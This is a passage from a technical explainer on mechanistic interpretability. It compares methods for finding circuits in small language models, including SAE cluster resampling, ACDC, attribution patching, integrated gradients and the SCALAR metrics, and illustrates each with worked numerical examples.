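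3. Put the original activations back, move to the SAE after the next layer, and repeat the search there.
4. If a token position loses all its latents at one SAE, leave that position out at every later SAE too.

Thirty nodes have about a billion possible subsets, so the debugger can't try them all. Removing latents one at a time is much faster but may miss the smallest set. If one latent carries the same information as two others combined, removing it first leaves the circuit with two latents where one would have been enough.

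Sometimes the reconstruction error alone puts the KL divergence above the threshold before the search begins. The debugger then carries on removing latents that make no difference.

Lai and colleagues also noticed latents whose removal brings the output *closer* to the original. This resembles the effect of removing the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, but Lai and colleagues hadn't expected it with KL divergence, which treats any change as a departure from the original. If the reconstruction were perfect, the KL divergence would start at zero and no removal could lower it, so the effect must involve the reconstruction error. They thought the effect was stronger than chance would produce and left the explanation to future work.

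The rule about token positions could exclude a position that matters in later layers. In GPT-2 small's circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store", the previous-token heads record at "went" that "John" came just before. The word "went" itself is irrelevant, so a search like this one could drop its position at the embeddings. The rule would then exclude that position from the later layers, where the model uses the information it holds.

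### Scoring the edges

The residual stream after each layer carries all the information that later layers receive. A latent after layer 1 can therefore affect layer 3 only through the stream after layer 2, so the graph needs edges only between neighbouring SAEs.

For each latent in the circuit, the debugger finds the upstream latents that could influence it, which are those at the same token position or an earlier one. It replaces the value of one upstream latent $u$ with values from other inputs and records how the downstream latent $d$ responds. The weight of the edge is the mean squared change,

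$$w(u \to d) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} (d - d_s)^2,$$

where $d$ is the original value of the downstream latent and $d_s$ its value under the $s$-th of $S$ replacements. If the original value is 3 and four replacements give 3, 1, 2 and 2, the squared changes are 0, 4, 1 and 1, and the weight is 1.5.

Squaring discards the sign of the change, so the weight doesn't show whether the upstream latent raised or lowered the downstream one. The weight also doesn't measure importance for the final prediction, because an upstream latent may strongly affect a downstream latent that hardly affects the next character.

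The debugger also scores edges between groups of latents by replacing an upstream group all at once and measuring the squared change across the downstream group. The lines in its drawings show these group scores by default, and selecting a latent shows the individual scores.

### Cluster resampling

Removing a latent still requires a replacement value. Lai and colleagues found that zero ablation and ordinary resampling both left many redundant latents in the circuit. Their alternative, *cluster resampling*, uses the fact that latents are often correlated, so a few may be enough to work out the values of the rest.

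Suppose a prompt ends in "th", and the debugger is testing whether it can keep just one latent at the "h", which is active when "h" follows "t" and has a value of 1.9. Cluster resampling works like this:

1. Look up the stored value of that latent at every position in the training text.
2. Find the 256 positions where its value is closest to 1.9. Most of these will probably be other places where "h" follows "t". (With several kept latents, the search looks for positions that are close on all of them together.)
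3. Give the removed latents the values they have at positions drawn from these 256.
4. Run the rest of the model and measure the KL divergence from the original output. Average over 64 draws.

If one of the removed latents represents "this letter is h", its replacement value will be close to the original, because the letter is also "h" at nearly all the positions in the cluster. Removing that latent barely changes the output, so it can be left out.

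Ordinary resampling draws the removed latents' values $z_R$ from $p(z_R)$, their distribution over the whole text. Cluster resampling draws them from $p(z_R \mid z_K \approx z_K^{\text{ref}})$, their distribution where the kept latents $z_K$ are close to their values on the reference input.

Cluster resampling also makes unusual combinations of latent values less likely, because it takes replacement values from positions where the kept latents have similar values. Ordinary resampling might pair a kept latent for "h after t" with a value from the middle of "love", a combination that later layers would not normally receive.

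Many of the SAE latents partly encode token position because GPT-2's embeddings include it. The model needs this information, but Lai and colleagues wanted their circuits to show other things. They added position as an extra dimension in the search, so that a cluster favours tokens from similar positions. The replacement values can then supply the position, so the circuit needs no latent for it. Lai and colleagues decided against using only tokens from exactly the same position because that left too few to draw from.

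The extra dimension removed about four latents per circuit on average and seemed to help more with longer sequences. It mattered most at the embeddings, and Lai and colleagues left it out when selecting latents after the final layer. Like resampling in the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied, this method keeps much of the positional information out of the circuit by design. Most newer language models use rotary position embeddings, which don't add absolute positions to the residual stream, so Lai and colleagues don't expect these models to need the extra dimension.

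Cluster resampling is slow because every test compares the kept latents with stored values for the whole training text. It is still practical for a tiny model and a small training text. For larger models, Lai and colleagues suggest first finding a circuit with zero ablation, then using cluster resampling only to trim it.

### How much smaller the circuits became

Lai and colleagues compared the three kinds of ablation on random prompts from text held out from training, building 100 sample circuits with a KL threshold of 0.25. They used prompts three characters long because longer ones contain more positional information, which would have put the conventional methods at a disadvantage.

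A threshold of 0.25 is fairly loose. If the model gives one character a 90% probability and another 10%, the first can fall to about 58% before the KL divergence reaches 0.25. Ordinary resampling still couldn't meet the threshold. Cluster resampling, the new technique, produced the smallest circuits, followed by zero ablation. Lai and colleagues say that the new technique halved the size of their circuits overall. In one example, cluster resampling kept 20 latents with a mean KL divergence of 0.20 per layer, while zero ablation kept 59 with a mean of 0.18.

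Zero ablation beat ordinary resampling. Zero is the most common value for an SAE latent, though it can be a very unnatural one for the output of an attention head. Lai and colleagues suspect that ordinary resampling does badly because it activates too many latents. If ten latents are active and the circuit keeps five, the other five and the hundreds that were inactive all take values from other text, where about ten latents are usually active. The result has around 15 active latents, more than the later layers normally receive.

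### Being predictable is different from being used

The circuits with 20 and 59 latents come from tests that measure different things. Zero ablation tests whether the prediction holds without a latent's value, while cluster resampling tests whether it holds when the experimenter infers that value from the remaining latents.

Suppose latent B is always twice latent A in the training text, and the next layer reads only B. On the reference input, A is 2 and B is 4.

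| Latent removed | Latent kept | B after zero ablation | B after cluster resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 | 4 |
| B | A | 0 | About 4 |

Zero ablation correctly keeps B, the latent that the next layer uses. Under cluster resampling, the debugger can remove either A or B. If it tries B first, the nearest neighbours all have an A of about 2 and therefore a B of about 4, so the prediction doesn't change and B is removed. The debugger then keeps A, because removing it too would leave nothing to predict B from. The resulting circuit contains A, which has no effect on the next layer, instead of B.

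An experimenter could catch this mistake by changing A while holding B at its original value, because nothing downstream would change. But a low KL divergence from the node search doesn't rule out the mistake. It shows that, given the statistics of the training text, the kept latents carry enough information to reconstruct what the model needs. The model may get that information from latents the circuit leaves out.

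Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. Lai and colleagues wanted drawings that people can read, and ten latents that all indicate the letter "h" make a drawing longer while adding little information. But a smaller circuit is not necessarily better for a claim about which latents *cause* a prediction.

### Reading a circuit

The "o" at the end of "The King o" could begin several words, including "of", "on" and "our". To favour "f", the model has to bring information about the earlier words to the position of the "o".

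The debugger's circuit for this prompt contains a group of latents after layer 3 that together pick out the words "King" and "Lord". One of them, latent 27, has a value of about 0.86 here. In the training text, it responds to an "o" at the start of a word, often after a title, and the phrases that activate it most strongly include "Duke of", "King of" and "Prince of". Lai and colleagues conclude that the model uses a learned set of words for royalty and nobility to predict the "f".

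These descriptions come from inspecting similar passages in the training text. For each group of latents, the debugger lists positions where those latents have similar values, and a person looks for what the positions have in common. A group is often easier to interpret this way than a single latent. After layer 4, latent 37 mostly indicates that the next letter is "S", with some false positives. Latent 116 follows no clear pattern on its own, although it responds to the "U" at the end of certain names. When both have a value of about 0.6, they consistently pick out the "U" in "ESCALUS", a character in *Measure for Measure*.

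What a latent represents also depends on the size of its value. Latent 621 after layer 3 responds to the letter "y" in a word. At its 95th percentile it indicates the word "my", but at its median it is more sensitive to words that begin with "t" or contain an "h". Other latents track quantities, such as the length of a word or the position in the sequence. Labelling these latents with a single phrase, or treating them as on or off, would lose much of this information. Cluster resampling keeps it because it uses the values themselves to search for neighbours.

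The debugger's most useful result came from a circuit for "pleading". In the layer before last, a group of latents identifies words ending in "ing". When Lai and colleagues looked through the matching positions in the training text, they also found "unknit" and "phoenix", which suggested that the model had associated these words with the same spelling pattern. They correctly predicted that the model would misspell both. It completed each with "-ing", even though its training data contained the correct spellings.

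This is good evidence that they had read the latents correctly, because the prediction could have failed. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the circuit, because the clue came from one group of latents and a list of similar positions, not from the edges. A program that counted which letters tend to follow "ni" might also have suggested "ing". Lai and colleagues accept that there may be other ways to test the spelling of such a simple model, and hope that the approach will be useful for more complex behaviours in larger models.

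### How the debugger differs from path patching

Lai and colleagues describe cluster resampling as a form of activation patching. The search for nodes uses node interventions, since it replaces a latent's value for everything downstream.

The edge scores are closer to path patching. The debugger changes one upstream latent and records the value a downstream latent would take, which resembles run 3 of the procedure Wang and colleagues used for attention heads. It has no equivalent of run 4, which measures the effect on the model's output.

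The debugger's edge weight also measures the combined effect of all the routes between two latents. A layer's attention block and MLP are connected like the two blocks of the toy network, so an upstream latent can reach a downstream one at the same token position by four routes: the residual connection alone, attention alone, the MLP alone, or attention and then the MLP. From an earlier position, only the two routes that start with attention are available.

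A heavy edge may therefore involve no computation if a feature simply stays in the residual stream and the next SAE has its own latent for it. Lai and colleagues noticed that many latents in their circuits seemed to duplicate earlier ones. In a follow-up, *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), including Lai and Heimersheim, trained SAEs on a nearly identical model and let them reuse latents from earlier layers. At any given layer, about 55–75% of the active latents were reused.

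The opposite can happen too, with a light edge concealing two strong routes that cancel. Fillingham and colleagues derived a formula that separates the residual connection from the MLP. Leaving attention aside, the sensitivity of the downstream latents to small changes in the upstream ones is

$$J = W_{\text{enc}} W_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{enc}}\, M\, W_{\text{dec}},$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the upstream SAE's decoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the downstream SAE's encoder, and $M$ is the matrix of slopes of the MLP, including the normalisation before it. Only the active latents count. The left-hand term is the effect through the residual connection, and the other is the effect through the MLP.

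Suppose these terms are 0.9 and −0.7 for one pair of latents. If the upstream latent changes by 2, the residual connection raises the downstream latent by 1.8 and the MLP lowers it by 1.4, for a total change of 0.4. The squared change is 0.16, although the residual connection alone would give 3.24 and the MLP alone would give 1.96. Fillingham and colleagues derived the formula to train SAEs with fewer interactions between latents. They also cut individual connections in the model to see how its predictions changed. Neither their study nor the account of the debugger describes an experiment called path patching.

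Such an experiment would be a fairly small step from here. To test the route from one latent to another through the MLP alone, at one token position, an experimenter could do the following:

1. Run the model on the reference input and store the residual stream and the output of the attention block.
2. Multiply the desired change in the upstream latent by its decoder direction, and add the result to the stream that the MLP reads. Leave the residual connection and the attention block with their original values.
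3. Encode the layer's new output with the next SAE and record the value of the downstream latent.
4. In a fresh run on the reference input, change only that downstream latent to the recorded value. Let the later layers recompute, and measure the model's output.

Adding a change to the original stream, rather than rebuilding the stream from its latents, preserves the reconstruction error. The experimenter could then repeat the test for the other routes and compare them.

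### Five separate tests

The debugger tests the latents at each SAE separately and restores the original activations before moving to the next, so errors do not accumulate across SAEs. The low KL divergences therefore come from five separate experiments, none of which tests the whole circuit.

A circuit can pass all of its separate tests and still fail as a whole. Suppose latents P1 and Q1 after layer 1 both encode that the next letter is "f". After layer 2, P2 copies P1 and Q2 copies Q1, and the model predicts "f" if either P2 or Q2 is active. At layer 1, the debugger can zero-ablate Q1 without losing the prediction, because P1 still activates P2. It then restores Q1 and moves to layer 2, where it can remove P2 because Q2 is still active. The finished circuit consists of P1 and Q2. If the model ran with only those two latents, the prediction would fail, because Q2 needs Q1 to activate it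 and P1 affects the prediction only through P2.

The edge scores would reveal the problem in this case, since changing P1 has no effect on Q2. The problem would be harder to spot among dozens of partly overlapping latents. Testing a hypothesis in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would avoid it by replacing everything outside the circuit in a single run.

A model this small can feasibly run with several SAEs at once. Lai and Heimersheim had already done this in their joint-training experiment, where they inserted the reconstructions at every layer and measured the combined increase in loss. The same test with only the circuit's latents would not separate the effect of the missing latents from the accumulated reconstruction errors. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) treat each error as a separate node, which the experimenter can keep or ablate like any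 other.

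## How are the important connections found, ranked and cut?

An experimenter has to decide which edges belong to a circuit before testing the whole circuit in one run. In a version of the 216,000-parameter model with 512 latents in each SAE, two neighbouring SAEs have 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible edges between them. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Testing all of GPT-2 small's edges on 200 pairs of inputs takes more than six million runs, even with only one run per edge for each pair.

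### Pruning backwards from the output

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Replace the value on the edge with its value from the counterfactual input, leaving the sender's other edges alone.
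2. Run the model and measure the KL divergence from its original output.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge patched for good. Otherwise, restore it.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H \setminus e$ the circuit without edge $e$, the algorithm removes $e$ when

$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

The patches accumulate, so by the end every edge outside the circuit carries a counterfactual value. The final KL divergence therefore measures the circuit as a whole, unlike the separate tests in Lai and colleagues' debugger. But $\tau$ limits only the increase in divergence from each removal. If $\tau$ is 0.01, 500 removals could add 0.009 each and bring the total to 4.5.

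On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had identified all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. ACDC was worse at finding the negative name movers in the Mary-and-John task. Removing these heads improves the logit difference, so a search that used this metric dropped them. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds. In one experiment, the order in which ACDC tried the edges also changed the result.

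### Using a slope instead of a run

ACDC still needs a run for every edge. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects from gradients instead. If a node outputs $a$ on the reference input and $a'$ on the counterfactual, and $M$ is the metric, then

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M .$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of $a$. A single backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a network, gives the gradients for every activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching every node. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimated that the gradient method reduces the computation about 30,000-fold.

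The method also works for edges. Imagine that the receiver reads its own copy $x_r$ of the residual stream, while every other node reads the original. The score of an edge is the change in the sender's output $s$ times the gradient with respect to that copy:

$$\text{score}(s \to r) = (s' - s) \cdot \nabla_{x_r} M .$$

This is a linear estimate of a path patch. In the two-block toy network, $f_0$ changes from 4 to 0 and the slope of $f_1$ at its original input of 6 is 1, so the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ scores −4. The exact path patch gave −2, because $f_1$ stops falling once its input drops below 4.

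Nanda tested the estimates on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found that they matched exact patches well for attention head outputs but badly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. The estimates are linear, so they are more accurate for small changes than for large ones. Layer normalisation adds to the error, because the gradient does not capture any part of a patch that only lengthens or shortens the stream.

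Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, searched for circuits by scoring every edge, averaging the scores over pairs of inputs, and keeping the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. KL divergence can't be the metric here because it is at its minimum for the unpatched model. Its gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero.

Syed and colleagues' attribution patching method matched the hand-made circuits for the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks better than ACDC did, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on Python documentation. On the documentation task, which used a model small enough for exact tests, the method's estimates of edge effects correlated only weakly with the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. The estimates can evidently identify many of the edges that researchers had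 found by hand, even though they don't measure the edges' effects accurately. Syed and colleagues recommended using attribution patching to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

### Averaging the slope along a line

Attribution patching can also miss an effect completely. For example, the function $g(u) = \min(u, 4)$ rises with its input up to 4 and then stays flat. If the reference input is 10 and the counterfactual is 0, patching changes the output from 4 to 0, an effect of −4. But the slope at 10 is zero, so attribution patching estimates $-10 \times 0 = 0$. In the opposite direction, the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 10, although the output rises by only 4.

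*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the slope along the straight line between the two values:

$$(a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M\big(a + z(a' - a)\big)\, dz .$$

In the example, the slope is 0 for the first 60% of the way from 10 to 0 and 1 for the remaining 40%, so the average is 0.4, which gives the correct effect of −4. When only one activation moves, the exact integral always equals the exact effect. In practice, researchers average the slopes at a few points, which can introduce an error. Sampling at 7.5 and 2.5 gives an average slope of 0.5 and an estimate of −5.

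A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), credits Michael Hanna and colleagues with combining integrated gradients and edge attribution patching to make circuits more faithful. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a version that partially applies every patch at each step, then ranks the edges and uses a binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a chosen score. Patching all the edges together takes only a few passes for the whole graph, but each edge's gradients are measured while the other edges are also partly patched, so the average gradient need not equal the effect of patching that edge alone.

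A good ranking doesn't guarantee a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits chosen by integrated gradients with circuits chosen by ACDC at matched sizes. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the integrated gradients circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79–99%. One likely reason is that ACDC tests each removal with all earlier removals in place, whereas a ranking scores edges in an otherwise intact or partially patched model.

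### How wrong are the estimates?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied what attribution patching leaves out. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the exact effect is

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only $\nabla M \cdot \delta$. Suppose the metric is $M(a) = 10a - a^2$ and a patch changes $a$ from 3 to 1. The metric drops from 21 to 9, an effect of −12. The slope at 3 is 4, so attribution patching gives −8. The term with the Hessian supplies the missing −4.

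The full Hessian would be enormous, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network rather than the patched part. Across three model families, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

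For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and applied the correction at each. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary-and-John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
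| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary-and-John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary-and-John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |

A one-step correction can make the estimates worse, as it did for Pythia-410M, because the patch was too large for its effect to be approximated by a parabola. It also wouldn't help with the function that flattens at 4, since the curve is straight around 10. Five steps helped in every case in the table, but the factual-recall estimates for Gemma were still about 40% off.

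The correction also helps identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang's *reliability score* is the size of the Hessian term divided by the size of the original estimate, so it is 4/8 = 0.5 in the example above. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. In GPT-2, head 4.11, a previous-token head in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, had the seventh-largest exact effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

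A remedy that takes less computation is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to adjust the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates for many components err in the same direction on a single prompt. They patched a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computation for exact tests of the components with the largest estimates.

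A component's error also tends to be similar across prompts. Corrections learned on some prompts reduced the error in average effects on other factual-recall prompts by 75–79%. But Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for individual components don't make a circuit faithful when the experimenter patches everything outside it at once.

### Testing fewer heads

Another way to save computation is to keep the exact patches but test fewer heads, as Andersen and colleagues did in *accelerated path patching*. They pruned the model twice, once using each head's weights and activations, and once using its weights and the difference between its activations on the two inputs. They then ran path patching on every head that survived at least one pruning. Pruning based on differences alone could remove heads that a circuit needs but that behave the same way on both inputs.

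On average, pruning removed 56% of the heads from the search, and path patching can't recover a head once it has been removed. The accelerated procedure took about 60–93% less computation than ordinary path patching, but its circuits were somewhat worse, keeping an average of 70% of the original performance instead of 76%. In GPT-2 small, ordinary path patching found 21 heads for the Mary-and-John task, which kept 97% of the logit difference. The accelerated version found 19 heads, 18 of them the same, and kept 82%. In GPT-2 large, it found only 92 of the original 193 heads, and performance dropped from 93% to 68%.

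### Ranking connections between latents

In *SCALAR* (November 2025), Fillingham and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the edges between two SAEs in the 216,000-parameter model. They wanted to compare kinds of SAE by how few connections each needs to preserve the model's predictions.

Let $u$ be the vector of upstream latents. The value of a downstream latent $j$ is a function $f_j(u)$, which decodes the upstream latents, runs the part of the model between the two SAEs, and encodes the result. The score of the edge from latent $i$ to latent $j$ on one sample is

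$$a_{i \to j} = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial u_i}(z u)\, dz .$$

The line starts with every upstream latent at zero and ends with each at its actual value. Fillingham and colleagues approximated the integral with five points, repeated the calculation for 576 samples of training data, and ranked the edges by the root mean square of their scores. A second random sample gave nearly identical results.

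SCALAR scores an edge by its effect on the downstream latent, averaged over ordinary text, whereas ACDC and edge attribution patching score an edge by its effect on the model's output for a chosen behaviour. An edge can therefore rank highly in SCALAR even if the downstream latent hardly affects the model's prediction of the next character.

### A separate input for every downstream latent

To test the ranking, Fillingham and colleagues kept the top $n$ edges and cut all the others. For each downstream latent $j$ with at least one remaining edge, they did the following:

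1. Set every upstream latent without a permitted edge to $j$ to zero.
2. Decode the remaining latents, run the model up to the downstream SAE, and encode the result.
3. Keep the value of $j$ and discard the values of all the other downstream latents.

They then combined the values from these separate runs, decoded them, ran the rest of the model, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's output.

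Suppose the upstream latents are A = 2 and B = 3, and the downstream latents are P = A + B = 5 and Q = B − A = 1. To cut only the edge from A to Q, the experimenter calculates P with A = 2 and Q with A = 0. P stays at 5, and Q becomes 3. Setting A to zero for both would also have changed P from 5 to 3.

A therefore has a separate value for each reader, as in the treeified graph of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. SCALAR's cutting step is path patching between two SAEs, with zero as the replacement value, although Fillingham and colleagues don't call it path patching. As in the debugger, each edge still combines every route between its two latents.

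The procedure differs slightly from a strict path patch. It sets a downstream latent to zero if the latent has no permitted edges, whereas a path patch would calculate the latent with all its inputs at zero and might get a nonzero value because of the bias terms. The SAEs in this study keep only their ten largest latents. But each downstream latent is computed in a separate run, so the combined code can contain more or fewer than ten active latents, which the rest of the model would not normally receive.

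The separate runs also make the test slow. Scoring one pair of SAEs at 35 values of $n$ on 50 prompts took about 100 minutes on an Apple M4 computer.

### Two scores and three kinds of SAE

Plotting the KL divergence against the number of edges kept gives an *ablation curve*. The *absolute SCALAR score* is the area under this curve, and the *relative score* divides that area by $N$, the total number of possible edges:

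$$S_{\text{abs}} = \int D_{\text{KL}}(n)\, dn, \qquad S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{S_{\text{abs}}}{N} .$$

Lower is better for both. Fillingham and colleagues used TopK SAEs, each trained separately, as the baseline for two other designs.

*Jacobian SAEs* come from Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with the loss

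$$\text{reconstruction errors} + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the slope of downstream latent $i$ with respect to upstream latent $j$, $k$ is the number of active latents in each SAE, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most slopes towards zero. A slope can miss the effect of a larger change, as it did for the function that flattens at 4, but Farnik and colleagues found that the relationship between the latents was close to linear.

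With about 32,000 latents on each side, there are around a billion slopes per token, but only 32 latents on each side are active, so the calculation needs just 1,024 slopes. This shortcut doesn't work for attention, where latents at one position can affect latents at others, so the method is limited to MLPs.

Fillingham and colleagues designed *Staircase SAEs*, which reuse latents from earlier layers. Each SAE has all the latents of the earlier ones plus 512 more, so a feature that stays in the residual stream can keep the same latent. In a blinded comparison on GPT-2 small, evaluators preferred individual TopK latents 348 times and Staircase latents 342 times, with no preference in 310 cases, so the design didn't seem to make the latents harder to interpret.

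The published totals for the tiny model contain an arithmetic error. Fillingham and colleagues list the scores for the first two layers in units of 10,000 and those for the last two in units of 100,000. The published percentages match the sums of the listed numbers without any conversion. The last column gives the results with the units converted:

| Comparison with TopK SAEs | Score | Published result | Corrected result |
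|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, across the MLP | Both | 8.54% better | 1% better |
| Staircase, across the MLP and residual connection | Absolute | 19.24% better | 3% better |
| Staircase, across the MLP and residual connection | Relative | 59.67% better | 52% better |
| Staircase, across the whole transformer block | Absolute | 29.46% worse | 64% worse |
| Staircase, across the whole transformer block | Relative | 63.15% better | 72% better |

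The corrected 1% improvement for Jacobian SAEs is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. The penalty reduced the number of important connections in some layers but made the reconstructions worse. In the third layer, the strongest penalty raised the absolute score from 157,000 to 403,000. Fillingham and colleagues also calculated a version of the score that excludes reconstruction error, by comparing the output with that of a model that already uses the reconstructions. The same penalty lowered this version of the score from 103,000 to 9,500.

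### Why the two scores disagree

Staircase SAEs have more latents in later layers, so they also have more possible edges. Across a transformer block, they have between 2 and 20 times as many as TopK SAEs. But Fillingham and colleagues stopped every ablation curve at 262,144 edges. A Staircase SAE's relative score therefore divides an area measured over the same range by a larger number. Even if the two designs had identical curves, the Staircase SAEs would seem much better:

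| Transformer block | Possible edges, compared with TopK | Relative improvement if the curves were identical | Measured relative improvement | Measured absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times | 50% | 53% | 7% better |
| Second | 6 times | 83% | 73% | 65% worse |
| Third | 12 times | 92% | 83% | 107% worse |
| Fourth | 20 times | 95% | 89% | 126% worse |

In the last three blocks, the relative score improves only because its denominator is larger. Averaged over the tested range, Staircase circuits with the same number of edges reproduced the model's predictions less well. The relative score supports a claim about the share of possible connections that a pair of SAEs needs, but it doesn't show that Staircase SAEs give smaller circuits. Fillingham and colleagues note that adding inactive latents can improve the relative score, and that the absolute score can favour small SAEs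 with dense connections.

The absolute score is the better guide for claims about circuit size. By that measure, Staircase SAEs had a clear benefit in one place, the first layer's MLP and residual connection, where they more than halved the score. But the score provides little information about circuits small enough to read. Circuits with up to 1,000 edges make up only 0.4% of the range, so the area depends mostly on circuits with tens or hundreds of thousands of edges. The left end of the ablation curve is more useful for finding a readable circuit.

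Fillingham and colleagues repeated the comparison on three layers of GPT-2 small, using three prompts. The Staircase SAEs scored 38.7% better than the TopK SAEs on the relative measure but 22.6% worse on the absolute one. They had twice as many possible edges, so identical curves would have given a relative improvement of 50%. The curves stopped at a million edges, out of about 600 million for a TopK pair. Dividing the areas by that million-edge range gives an average KL divergence of about 6 to 10, so over most of that range neither design came close to preserving GPT-2's predictions.

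## What does a path's effect mean when paths interact or back each other up?

Most of these search methods score connections separately and then cut many of them at once. This is safe only if the effect of cutting several connections together is close to the sum of their separate effects, and often it isn't.

In the toy network, patching either of the two paths into $f_1(u) = \max(0, u - 4)$ lowers the output by 2 units. Patching both also lowers it by 2, which is half the sum of the separate effects. In the counterfactual run, restoring either path alone recovers nothing, because the input to $f_1$ exceeds the threshold only when both paths are restored.

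Now take a function for which one input is enough, $g(u, v) = \min(1, u + v)$, where both inputs are 1 on the reference and 0 on the counterfactual:

| | $f_1$ (needs both paths) | $g$ (needs only one) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of patching one path | 2 | 0 |
| Cost of patching both | 2 | 1 |
| Recovered by restoring one path | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter who used only noising would conclude that each path into $f_1$ is essential and that neither path into $g$ matters. Denoising would suggest the reverse.

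### The interaction term

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out exactly how the two tests differ. Let $Y(s, t)$ be the model's output when the patched part has its value from run $t$ and everything that bypasses it has its value from run $s$, with $r$ for the reference and $c$ for the counterfactual. Then

$$\text{denoising} = Y(c, r) - Y(c, c), \qquad \text{noising} = Y(r, r) - Y(r, c),$$

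and subtracting one from the other gives the *interaction*:

$$\text{INT} = Y(r, r) - Y(c, r) - Y(r, c) + Y(c, c).$$

Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*, which is the effect through the part while everything around it stays at its counterfactual value. Noising measures that effect plus the interaction. (Pearl's natural indirect effect, from the example of the drug and the aspirin, is the pure one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow later writers who use Pearl's name for the noising quantity.)

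For either path into $f_1$, the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +2, so noising gives 0 + 2 = 2. For either input to $g$, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so noising gives 1 − 1 = 0. A positive interaction means the part has a larger effect when the rest of the model is processing the reference input too, and a negative one means the rest of the model makes the part less necessary. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for paths as well as heads.

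The interaction is zero if the later computation simply adds the two contributions. Otherwise, it depends on how far the change of input moves the part ($\delta_M$), how far it moves the bypass ($\delta_B$), and how curved the later computation is:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B ,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian averaged over the region between the four runs. For example, if the output is the square of the sum of the two contributions, and they change from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 2, the interaction is 25 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 12. The second derivative of a square is 2, and 3 × 2 × 2 is also 12.

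Similar prompts therefore produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by each test and compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 when they are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For the sentences about Mary and John, it was 0.92 when the counterfactual swapped the names, but only 0.51 with three unrelated names. It was only 0.15 with the unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

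Compiled transformers, which researchers often use to check search methods, are a poor test of how well a method handles interactions. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, no part had any measurable interaction on any pair of inputs. A method can recover the circuit in those programs without handling the interactions found in trained models.

### Interactions in the name circuit

Head 9.9, a name mover, has the largest pure effect of any head in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Its effect is 2.58 units of logit difference under denoising, but the interaction is −2.28, so its effect under noising is only 0.29, which ranks 12th. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising.

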